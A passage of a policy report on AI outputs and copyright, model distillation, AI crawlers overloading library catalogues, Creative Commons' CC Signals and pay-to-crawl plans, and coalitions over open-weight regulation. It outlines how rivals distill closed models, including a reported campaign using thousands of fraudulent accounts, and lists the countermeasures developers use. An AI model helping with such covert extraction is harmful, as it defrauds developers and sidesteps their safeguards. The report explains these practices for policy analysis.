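Removing section 9(3) would mainly affect text and still images. British law protects sound recordings whether or not anyone was creative, so a recording of a song generated by a model would still be protected, just as a recording of birdsong is. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have provisions similar to section 9(3). The European Union and China do not. However, some Chinese courts have protected generated images because of the user's prompts or edits, so an image that is free to copy in the United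 States may be protected in China.

### Who wants outputs to be free?

Creative Commons argued in 2020 that material which AI produces without human originality belongs in the public domain, because copyright is meant to encourage people to create and machines don't need that incentive. It also argued that new rights would shrink the stock of material that everyone can build on. In the United States, putting a Creative Commons licence on a purely AI-generated picture gives permission that nobody needs. Kandpal and colleagues had similar doubts about licences on AI-generated material when they built the Common Pile.

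Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that wholly generated works should carry no copyright, and the group opposed changing the Copyright Act to say so. But many of the group's members are writers who may use AI, and the paper criticizes the Copyright Office for not explaining how much control an author needs to claim copyright or what evidence authors should keep.

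American library groups also favour the existing rule. The Association of Research Libraries welcomed the Copyright Office's report, as Price (2025) notes in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*. The Library Copyright Alliance's 2023 principles were slightly more generous to users than the office later was, since they allowed that someone's prompts might control a model enough to make the result a work of human authorship, which could be copyrighted.

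The writer Cory Doctorow, who has long worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, makes a different argument, on behalf of artists. If a film studio can't own what a model generates, anyone can copy and sell it, and the studio has to keep paying people to get something it can own. This gives artists some bargaining power without limiting anyone's right to train a model. This is a good argument, but the ten-minute edit to *American Cheese* suggests that a studio might need to pay for very little of their time.

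Supporters of protection have in mind someone like a small game developer who generates hundreds of background pictures and then finds them all in a competitor's game. Some respondents to the British consultation suggested a shorter right, lasting two to ten years, to match the small effort involved. Only about a third of respondents answered a question about how removing protection would affect their own organisation, but 41% of those expected some harm, often from confusion about what copyright would still cover.

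The evidence doesn't support a new right. The British government found little sign that anyone uses the existing one, and more money goes into AI in the United States and China, which have no equivalent, than in Britain. Many British respondents also wanted the right removed in order to protect human artists from machine competition. Removing it may not have that effect, because a publisher deciding whether to hire an illustrator may find a generated picture more attractive if it is free to copy.

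### Training one model on another's answers

Most individual outputs have little commercial value, but a rival can use millions of them for distillation. In the form Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible answer. Suppose both models have to complete "The capital of Australia is". An ordinary training text gives only one next word, "Canberra". The teacher might give Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.02, so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible.

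If *p* is the teacher's probability for each word and *q* is the student's, training reduces −Σ *p* log *q* over all the words. This sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Closed services usually return text without the full probabilities, so a rival has to use a cruder method:

1. Collect questions in the areas where the student is weak, such as repairing software.
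2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with any reasoning it shows.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Fine-tune the student to reproduce the rest.

Half a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would total 500 million tokens and cost $5,000 at $10 per million tokens. Qwen3 8B's developers trained it on about 72,000 times as much text. This comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because the student must already have learned language from a large body of text before it can benefit much from the teacher's answers. But it shows why a company with few chips would want those answers.

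Researchers often use the technique, or something close to it. Chang and colleagues trained Olmo on passages that GPT-4 had written. A library might pay for a closed model to describe 20,000 photographs, then train its own small model on those descriptions to describe the next million.

### What can a developer do about it?

Ross Intelligence lost its case because it had copied summaries written by Westlaw's human editors. If a model had written the summaries without human help, Thomson Reuters would have had no copyright in them. Extending copyright to AI outputs wouldn't necessarily help AI developers. Under the British rule, the copyright usually goes to the person who wrote the prompt, so a company distilling Claude would own the copyright in the answers to its prompts.

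Developers therefore rely first on contracts. The terms of service for leading closed models generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. A developer can sue customers who break this term or close their accounts. But the terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as a rival who collects answers that a customer posted on a public website. Winning in an American court may also achieve little against a company whose staff and computers are in China.

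American judges may not always enforce such a term. In 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed a lawsuit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects web pages. Alsup reasoned that X, which did not own its users' posts, was trying to create a private copyright system through state law. Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts that restrict copying, and an AI company suing over answers that nobody owns would need its case to come before one of them.

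The dispute is awkward for libraries too. A ban on training with uncopyrighted text is a form of contract override, which IFLA opposes when journal publishers impose it on researchers. The library with the photographs probably isn't building a competitor to Claude, but it would have to read the terms closely to be sure.

Developers can use technical limits to hinder distillation without going to court. They can cap the number of questions per account, withhold probabilities, summarise the model's reasoning instead of showing it in full, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. But a question sent for distillation looks much like any other. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer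 could easily reach. Checking every customer's identity would catch more distillation, but would make it harder for people to ask questions privately.

Other laws cover only some of the conduct. US trade secret law allows people to learn how a product works by studying it, but not to obtain secrets by misrepresentation, so a trade secret claim would depend more on the use of false accounts than on the training itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies more clearly to someone who gets around a block than to someone who only breaks the terms of service, especially since the Supreme Court read the law narrowly in 2021. The government could also put a foreign developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that would punish the company without retrieving what its model had learned.

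### Safety and commerce

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei asked for policies to deter "industrial-scale distillation operations". He says distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks China could get within a few months of the United States this way, but not overtake it.

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) describes distillation as "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and places it in a long tradition of building on earlier technology. But its signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them. Amodei replied that this was the measure he had in mind.

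The two sides are closer than the public argument suggested, but neither defined what makes extraction unlawful. Since outputs carry no copyright, the reason will often be that the customer lied or broke terms of service written by the company that sells the model. Without a narrower legal definition, closed developers would largely decide which kinds of learning from their models are legitimate.

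Two examples show the difference between the safety concern and the commercial one. Suppose an American start-up distils Claude and its model passes every government safety test. Anthropic would still lose customers to a cheaper rival, but hardly anyone would be in more danger. Now suppose a Chinese company builds an equally capable model entirely from its own data and publishes the weights without testing it for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's terms of service would not apply to that release, but it would worry safety researchers just as much as if the company had distilled Claude. The two cases support Masnick's complaint that a crackdown on distillation mainly protects the seller, at least where a government can require safety tests.

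The remaining safety argument is that a student model trained on a better model's outputs may reach a dangerous level of ability sooner, without the teacher model's filters and monitoring, which stay on the original company's servers. Even a small delay could help defenders. Distillation should spread general skill in coding or reasoning better than knowledge the teacher refuses to give, since refusals contain little biology to learn from. The importance of distillation is also uncertain, as Ball's and Lambert's doubts about its role in Kimi K3 suggest.

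Anthropic can also be accused of inconsistency, because it defended training Claude on books without their authors' permission as fair use and now objects when others train on Claude's answers. Under copyright law, the rivals have the stronger case, because authors own their books and nobody owns most of Claude's answers. Anthropic can reasonably distinguish between buying a book to scan it and opening thousands of accounts under false names. But that distinction only justifies a rule against fraud, rather than a general right to stop others from learning from a model's answers.

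### Do labels limit reuse or improve the record?

A label that identifies a picture as AI-generated doesn't give anyone a right to control it. In the United States it may even encourage copying, because it suggests that some or all of the picture is free to use. The Copyright Office already requires a similar disclosure from people who register works. If more than a trivial part came from a model, they must briefly disclaim that part, as they would text from the public domain. The office argued in Allen's case that the requirement lets courts and the public rely on the register.

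The copyright register is only a partial record. Authors don't have to register their works to get copyright, and the office mostly relies on what applicants tell it. Authors Alliance observes that applicants have to provide very little information about how they used AI, and no documentation. Their disclaimers of AI-generated material are also too general to help someone who wants to copy one part of a composite picture.

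Hidden watermarks could help a developer show that a rival trained on its outputs. Some developers can watermark text by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that software can detect. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of this pattern. The developer would still need a contract or some other legal basis for a claim.

Labels on AI outputs help libraries mainly by showing where something came from. Suppose a town library receives a self-published local history with a photograph captioned "Market Street, 1911". If the author generated the image with AI last year, a historian needs to know that more than whether anyone owns it. A note in the catalogue would keep readers from mistaking the image for a real photograph, without restricting access to the book. It would also let people who build training sets leave out machine-generated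 material.

A library can't treat a missing label as proof that a person made a picture. Files often lose embedded information when people edit them or take screenshots, and someone running an open-weight model can usually switch off its watermark. A careful cataloguer would record who described the picture as generated or genuine, and when, and keep the original file so others can check it. Most books will fall somewhere between entirely human-written and entirely AI-generated. A single "AI" label would hide the difference between an author who used a chatbot to correct commas and one who generated whole chapters.

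The UK government found broad support for labelling in principle, but many respondents wanted plain labels only for wholly AI-generated material and a more flexible approach to AI-assisted work. Britain doesn't require labels on either. The government had planned a taskforce on labelling, with an interim report due in autumn 2026, and the parliamentary committee wrote in October to ask whether it still expected to publish that report.

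## Why are open-culture groups limiting machine access to shared works?

Since 2024, automated programs that copy web pages, called crawlers or bots, have repeatedly slowed or crashed the websites of libraries, archives and museums, making their catalogues hard or impossible to use. Many of these crawlers seem to be collecting material to train AI models. People who share their work online also complain that AI companies profit from it and give nothing back. This is a separate problem, because a company can crawl slowly enough to do no harm to a server and still give nothing back, or contribute generously and still crash a small archive by accident.

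### What happened to one library's catalogue

In December 2024, as students prepared for exams, users repeatedly could not get into the online catalogue at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). Normal heavy use is about 100 simultaneous searches, according to Panitch (2025) in *Library IT vs. the AI bots*, but the logs recorded 500 or more.

Catalogues are unusually easy to overload because readers can narrow a search with filters, such as language, date and subject. Twenty on/off filters make over a million combinations (2²⁰), and a crawler that follows every link requests them one after another. UNC's catalogue received 15 searches combining "Finnish" and "Music" in all of November, and 11,329 on 4 December alone.

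*Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani et al., 2025) describes how blocking the busiest internet addresses failed because the requests came from hundreds of thousands of addresses, each making only about ten a minute. But many requests used 15 or more filters, which a person would hardly ever do. On 5 December the library's engineers began blocking any off-campus address that repeatedly used more than a set number of filters, a limit they varied between 8 and 12.

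Requests to the catalogue fell by 81%, from 3,604,924 in the week before the change to 673,031 in the week after. The engineers counted all requests, including those from readers, although ARL describes the fall as a cut in malicious requests. The number of separate addresses hardly changed because each could make a request before the filter caught it.

The engineers said the filter was enough for nearly a month. Then the crawlers started using fewer search filters and even more addresses. When the library briefly blocked all of China, the traffic moved to Brazil almost immediately. A commercial firewall worked for about another month. The engineers then added Cloudflare Turnstile, which checks whether a visitor's browser seems to belong to a person, usually without asking the visitor to do anything. They applied it only to filtered searches from outside the university, at most once a day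 per visitor. Together with the original filter, Turnstile ended the outages on the pages it protected, and only two legitimate users reported trouble in the first four months.

Nobody has proved who sent the December traffic. Some crawlers in an earlier wave had identified themselves, including Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but the later ones posed as ordinary browsers on home internet connections. Casden and colleagues suspect a residential proxy network, which routes requests through many households' connections. Panitch reports a consensus among librarians that somebody was gathering text for language models. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the timing and scale of the traffic.

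### How common is the problem?

In spring 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, which helps museums and libraries put collections online, surveyed institutions about bots. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports that 39 of the 43 respondents had seen a recent rise in traffic. Of those, 27 blamed bots collecting AI training data and another seven thought such bots might be contributing. Weinberg warns that institutions with problems were probably more likely to reply. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), whose members run free online collections of research, also ran a survey. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, over 90% of the 66 repositories that responded had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week. The same caution applies to these results.

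These surveys can't show what share of all libraries have the problem, but it has continued. In July 2026, CLEVNET, an Ohio library network, told users that AI bots were slowing and sometimes interrupting its catalogue (*Important Notice About Aspen Catalog Availability*, 2026).

Websites have traditionally managed crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, and Weinberg found that the file doesn't currently stop bots from overwhelming collections. Many institutions are reluctant to require a login, partly because they put their collections online so that anyone could see them.

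Cruder defences can also hurt the research that repositories exist to support. COAR (2025) found that some institutions that blocked machines had accidentally shut out the indexes and aggregators that help people find papers. *Dealing with AI Bots* (Goldenberg-Hart) reports that COAR later published guidance on the available defences and concluded that there was no "silver bullet". UNC needed at least seven people for almost a week just to contain the first attack, and a small archive may have no staff who can do this work.

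### Wikimedia sells a faster route

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has a similar problem on a much larger scale. Human readers tend to visit the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of these that are cheap to send. Bots also request obscure pages, which it has to fetch from its main data centre at greater cost. Weinberg cites the foundation's 2025 finding that 65% of its most expensive traffic came from bots.

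The foundation has responded partly by giving heavy users a better way to get the material. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, has supplied large customers with a fast, structured feed of articles since 2021. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the customers. It also released a free dataset of English and French articles in April 2025 to give AI developers less reason to scrape the site.

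Wikipedia's text remains under an open licence, so these customers are paying for reliable delivery rather than permission to use it. The arrangement addresses both complaints without reducing other readers' access. Few archives could copy it, however, because AI companies will pay for a constantly updated encyclopedia but probably not for a feed of one county's maps.

### Creative Commons asks for something in return

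For most of its history, Creative Commons encouraged people to allow as much reuse as they could. Its CC BY licence lets anyone copy and adapt a work for any purpose, including profit, if they credit its creator. Supporters of open access expected machines to use shared works too. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions About CC Signals* (2026), by the university librarian Rick Anderson, notes that the education scholar John Willinsky was arguing in 2006 for automated indexing of research.

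In 2019 IBM released a dataset of a million faces from openly licensed Flickr photographs to help researchers build facial recognition. Few of the photographers had imagined this use when they chose a licence. By 2021 Creative Commons was calling, in its strategy, for an approach to sharing that "transcends copyright" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Creative Commons 2025 Strategy*).

In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed CC Signals, a set of machine-readable requests to AI developers. A museum with photographs online could use them to ask anyone who trained a model on its collection for one of four things: credit, support for the museum, a contribution to shared resources, or the open release of the resulting model. Creative Commons wanted to keep material available to machines and get something in return, so none of the signals meant "do not train on this". It said in *Introducing CC Signals*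 (2025) that the signals might be legally binding in some cases and only "normative in others".

Many people disliked the proposal. *We Asked, You Answered*, Creative Commons' August 2025 summary of the comments, reported strong demand for an opt-out and a fear that the organization was putting AI companies before creators. People also doubted that companies that ignored robots.txt would respond to a mere request. Even Belshaw, a Creative Commons fellow, made this objection in *Is CC Signals the new robots.txt?*

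Creative Commons eventually agreed with much of this. In *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026), it accepted that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". It also said that conditional access is sometimes better than none.

*From Signals to Infrastructure* (May 2026) describes what Creative Commons now wants to build. Credit, previously one of the optional requests, would become mandatory. The organisation concedes that developers can't always trace a trained model's output to its sources, so it will start with systems that look up documents as they answer, where tracing is easier. It also supports limited opt-outs from AI use and is developing a legal tool for large collections. A library could use it to set enforceable terms for companies that download in bulk, with an exemption for uses in the public interest.

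CC Signals doesn't exist yet. Creative Commons originally planned an early version for November 2025. In July 2026, after a workshop where experts disagreed about the whole idea, *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* announced that Creative Commons would first develop the tool with a few collections. After a meeting in Chicago that November, Creative Commons said it was preparing to release an early version in early 2027.

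### Charging crawlers

Creative Commons has also taken an interest in pay-to-crawl, in which a website charges machines for access. Suppose an AI company wants 200,000 pages from a newspaper's archive. Creative Commons' *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025) describes the parts that most of these systems have in common, and in this case they would work roughly as follows:

1. The company's crawler identifies itself, often with a cryptographic signature, because the name a crawler gives and its internet address are easy to disguise.
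2. The newspaper's system looks up the rules for that crawler. It might let a search engine in free, slow down a heavy user, and charge an AI developer.
3. The system quotes a price, which may be per page, by volume of data or by subscription. At a tenth of a cent per page, the archive would cost $200.
4. The company pays automatically, either to the newspaper or to an intermediary such as the web services company Cloudflare.
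5. The system delivers the pages and records the transaction.

A website can state its terms in a common format called Really Simple Licensing (RSL). Before the first full version came out in December 2025, Creative Commons persuaded RSL's designers to include a "contribution" option. *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) explains that an AI developer could satisfy this by giving money or in-kind help to the collection itself or to the wider community that produces such material.

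Two days later Creative Commons published its position on charging, which the education writer Stephen Downes (2025) quotes as "cautiously supportive". It hoped that sites that can charge machines would stay free for people instead of putting everything behind a paywall. But in *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl* it also warned that rights holders could use these systems to make excessive profits, and that whoever runs them could gain a lot of control over the web. It therefore proposed seven principles. Among other things, web hosts should not switch charging on by default, and sites should be able to slow heavy traffic without blocking it. Researchers and libraries should keep their access, and nobody should track what people do with the material afterwards.

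### What binds a company that ignores the terms?

A CC signal has almost no force by itself. Anderson points out that the 2025 draft described the signals as criteria that developers "must meet", although they were requests. If training on a work is legal without its owner's permission, as two American judges found in the cases before them, the developer needs no licence and can ignore the conditions. By contrast, a statutory opt-out, like the one in Europe's text-mining law, can remove a legal permission the developer would otherwise have.

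Pay-to-crawl is easier to enforce because a server can refuse to send a page until someone pays. But it works only on crawlers the server can identify. The ones that overwhelmed UNC looked like thousands of home users, so a payment system would have had nobody to bill. Without good detection, only the companies that identify their crawlers honestly pay. Creative Commons also says, in its fourth principle, that ignoring a payment system should not turn "an otherwise lawful use into an illegal act".

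The planned tool for large collections might bind companies more firmly, perhaps through a contract they accept before downloading. It would constrain a company less if the company found the same openly licensed works elsewhere on the web, where others may legally have posted copies. The tool therefore seems most promising for collections that change often or are too big to copy casually, because a company would have a reason to deal with the library that maintains them.

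### The licences stay as they are

Creative Commons has not changed its existing tools while developing these new ones. *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, its 3 September 2026 announcement of new advice, says that the advice is not substantially different. Creative Commons still advises people to choose the most flexible licence that meets their goals, while recognising that some circumstances call for a stricter one.

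The reasoning is that a stricter licence often restricts the wrong people. A historian who forbids adaptations of a textbook may stop a teacher from translating it, but in many countries an AI company can still train on it under a copyright exception. *CC License Guidance* says the only sure way to keep a work out of AI is not to share it. Some favour stricter licences anyway. In May, Creative Commons complained that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large scholarly publisher, was recommending a licence that forbids both commercial use and adaptation.

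The guidance keeps the six existing licences and two public-domain tools and adds no clause about AI. A new clause couldn't have helped people who had already released their work, because the licences are irrevocable. Creative Commons had explained in April why it didn't want one. The licences cover only copyright and closely related rights, and people rely on every copy of a licence meaning the same thing. Creative Commons users also disagree too deeply to settle on one new rule. Some consider any control beyond copyright a betrayal of the open movement, and others think such control is essential.

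The September guidance is less of a retreat from openness than the plans for CC Signals might suggest. Creative Commons still gives the same advice to a photographer who wants to share a picture, but it would change what a museum holding 100,000 pictures may demand from a company that wants them all.

### Is conditional access still open?

In May, Downes (2026) wrote that Creative Commons' work now had "everything to do with locking down content", and asked why it didn't simply join a consortium for digital rights management, the technology that publishers use to control copying. He wanted it to help create free language models that everyone could use, so people wouldn't have to pay multinationals. He had already dismissed the seven principles for pay-to-crawl as unable to protect a free web. When Creative Commons said in February that communities were asking for more control, he asked who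 had appointed it to speak for them.

Creative Commons had set out its answer that month in *How to Keep the Internet Human*, an essay by a lawyer who had left the open movement to work on privacy. The essay argues that open-licensing advocates were wrong to treat the limits of copyright as the limits of ethics. Nobody should own a fact, but people who take millions of facts from a shared collection may still owe something to those who built it. The essay proposes judging a restriction partly by whether it concentrates or spreads power.

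That test is sensible but hard to apply. A fee that Google can easily pay and EleutherAI can't would concentrate power, even if the money went to a deserving library. The exemption for public-interest uses is meant to prevent this, but Anderson notes that Creative Commons hasn't defined "public interest". Somebody would have to decide, for example, whether a university laboratory that trains a model with a company's money qualifies. Anderson also asks whether it is in the spirit of openness for a creator to define responsible use for everyone else.

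Downes is right to object to conditions that depend on who someone is or what they plan to do. CC BY has none by design, and a collection with such conditions is less open than one without them, even if the reasons are good. His objection is weaker against limits on traffic. UNC's filter didn't restrict what anyone could do with a catalogue record, and without it readers couldn't reliably reach the records. A library can protect its servers by limiting the speed and volume of requests, without asking anyone's purpose. If it also wants payment or credit, it needs conditions based on identity or purpose, which are more controversial.

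The free models he proposes would help people who can't afford commercial ones, and the Common Pile shows that developers can train small models on openly licensed text. But developers of free models would need to crawl or download the same collections, so the load on libraries' servers wouldn't fall.

### Gates around servers and gates around models

AI developers use many of the same methods to restrict access for safety reasons. They may check who their customers are, give researchers special access and forbid certain uses, much as a library might do with crawlers. But safety restrictions and limits on crawlers have to meet very different standards.

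UNC's filter let through 673,031 requests in a week and still succeeded, because the server could handle that many. Access controls on dangerous model weights fail if even one person takes a copy. A library can also experiment, loosening a block that shuts out too many readers or tightening one that lets in too many bots, whereas nobody can tighten the rules on weights that are already public.

A company can also fix a library's bandwidth problem by paying for what it uses, but payment would not make a would-be bioterrorist any safer to supply. Identity checks are also more central to safety restrictions than to server protection. A developer worried about misuse wants to know who the customer is and what they are doing, while a library only needs to know that a visitor isn't flooding the site. Creative Commons wants payment systems to collect no more data than billing requires.

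Crawler blocks also do little to keep hazardous material out of training data, because they respond to traffic rather than content. UNC's engineers, for example, were protecting catalogue records about Finnish music. One of the original CC signals could even work against safety restrictions, since it asked developers to release the resulting model openly in return for using the data. That would be harmless for a small model, but for one that could help make a biological weapon, it would encourage the release that safety researchers want to prevent.

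No open-culture or library group appears to have linked the two causes. Creative Commons comes closest in its February essay, which lists "prohibitions on harmful use cases" among the boundaries that people who share knowledge might want. The essay's examples of abuse are facial surveillance built with openly licensed photographs and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI. It doesn't mention weapons or open weights, although Creative Commons' founder, Lessig, has worried publicly about open weights. ARL's concern about machine access is with sensitive records.

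A ban on harmful uses could in principle cover dangerous models as well as surveillance, but it would probably be as hard to enforce as the ban on military use in Meta's licence.

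## Which coalitions have formed, and what holds them together?

Since 2023, open-source developers, civil liberties groups and AI companies have signed a series of joint letters against limits on open models. Most signatories of the early letters were charities and researchers. The main letter of July 2026 came from technology companies, and almost none of the charities signed it. Groups that disagree about whether model weights should be open have also formed alliances over government retaliation and the replacement of human performers.

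### An exemption in Europe's AI Act

In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, six organisations published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They were Creative Commons; EleutherAI; Hugging Face; GitHub, a website where programmers share code; LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models; and Open Future, a European think tank. They wanted lawmakers to make clear that the Act's duties don't apply to people just because they develop open-source components and post them in a public repository. They also wanted separate, proportionate duties for open general-purpose models. But they accepted that openness alone doesn't ensure good results and that AI needs regulation.

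One of their examples was Lensa, an app that turned photographs of women into sexualised pictures. Its image model, Stable Diffusion, was trained on LAION's open dataset, so a reporter could search the dataset and find specific images that contributed to this output.

The final Act gave them part of what they wanted. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains that developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to give technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish the same summary of training data as other developers. The exemption doesn't cover anyone who charges for the model, or any model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes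 if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times its parameters times its training tokens. By that estimate, the Comma model trained on two trillion tokens took about 8 × 10²² operations, below even the 10²³ at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose (PPC Land, 2026). Qwen3 8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴, so its developer has duties but can use the exemption. Osborne cites an estimate that 25 models had passed 10²⁵ by February 2025, including Mistral Large 2, whose weights anyone could download.

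The exemption therefore mostly helps people whose models don't worry safety researchers. The six organisations aren't solely responsible for it, because the European Parliament had already put an open-source exemption in its draft, and they used their paper to ask lawmakers to improve it.

### The 2023 statement and the 2024 letter

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared in autumn 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and collected 1,821 signatures. The signatories included the heads of Creative Commons, the Open Source Initiative and the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), as well as Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales and EFF's legal director. Senior people from Meta and the French AI company Mistral also signed, along with an investor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and government ministers from France and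 Taiwan.

The signatories agreed that open models carry risks but called openness "an antidote, not a poison". They thought the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent catastrophe was "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Such a varied group could easily agree because the statement asked for no particular law and acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release models.

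In March 2024, while NTIA was studying open weights, Mozilla and CDT organised a more specific letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*. It was signed by 23 organisations and 24 academics. The organisations included Creative Commons, EFF, the Open Source Initiative, Public Knowledge, EleutherAI and Ai2, as well as the National Fair Housing Alliance and the free-market R Street Institute. Library Futures, an advocacy group for libraries' digital rights, also signed, although library groups have generally been silent on open weights.

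The letter's signatories asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk and to find a better proxy for danger than the amount of computing used in training. They preferred enforcing laws against particular harms to restricting weights, which they thought might be impractical or unconstitutional. They also asked that agencies responsible for civil rights, competition and science, as well as national security, review any export controls on AI models. Creative Commons' *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency* stressed the letter's admission that openness may sometimes make risks worse. Mozilla's own announcement (2024) more bluntly accused closed companies of using fears of misuse to stifle competition.

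NTIA's report that July largely adopted the letter's approach to marginal risk and recommended no immediate restrictions. The letter's request about export controls had less lasting effect. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without interagency review.

### California's SB 1047 splits the coalition

SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to test them and take precautions against "critical harms", such as weapons of mass destruction or attacks on infrastructure. It covered both open and closed models.

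Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener on 8 August, in a letter that Mozilla (2024) published. They objected most to a rule requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" that neither a model nor modified versions of it would cause such harm. They argued that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Open-weight developers would have found such a promise especially hard to make. The comparison is weaker as an argument about danger, because a criminal can write a ransom note without a word processor. The three organizations also worried that ordinary models would soon exceed the bill's computing threshold. But they praised its plan for CalCompute, a public service that would give researchers computing power.

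The legislature passed the bill in late August. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the damage to open source, and warned that the bill would make AI "less safe — not more".

Members of the coalition behind the March letter took opposite sides on SB 1047. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists three of them: R Street, the tech-industry coalition Chamber of Progress, and Engine, which speaks for start-ups. Accountable Tech, which also signed the March letter, sponsored a petition in favour of the bill that more than 7,000 people signed. In March they had all agreed that policy should follow evidence of marginal risk, but with SB 1047 they had to decide what to do before that evidence was available.

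The bill's supporters were just as varied. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several other unions and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. It also offered journalists Lessig as an expert who supported the bill, six months after Creative Commons, which he founded, had joined the openness letter. AI companies were also split. Anthropic thought the bill was good on balance, while OpenAI opposed it, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

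Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Covington & Burling, a law firm, reports that he objected to cost and computing thresholds because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. The March letter had made a similar criticism of computing thresholds. Earlier in September, Newsom had spoken of a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". The open-source groups got the result they wanted, though his main objection supports regulating more small models as well as fewer large ones.

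### Two weeks in July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models. The article argued that all models should be tested and that access to the American market should depend on the results.

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had been trying to restrict Chinese open models since 2025. Besides the Entity List, officials had considered three other methods:

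- an official warning about Chinese AI labs, to discourage American companies from using their models
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- rules based on the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of these plans, but some had since left. David Sacks, the outside adviser to the White House, said the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

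Later that week the White House tried to distinguish openness from copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, praised ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

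The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it, but its most visible supporter was Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips. Huang shared the letter in his first post on X. It argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It conceded that they carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It asked the government to expand access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

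The copy on NVIDIA's website has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects. Within days there were 77. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American lab that had not signed. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. A later August version has about 270, including NVIDIA, EleutherAI, Amazon, Spotify and the publisher of WordPress.

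On 27 July, Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), rejecting both a ban and the letter's claim that openness helps safety. The next day, employees of leading AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison gives a total of 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had signed the letter against premature restrictions on open models a few days before Pachocki signed this one. The two positions are compatible, because the second letter was about how fast AI advances rather than who may download it. But a government that wanted to pace the frontier might well have to restrict some open releases too.

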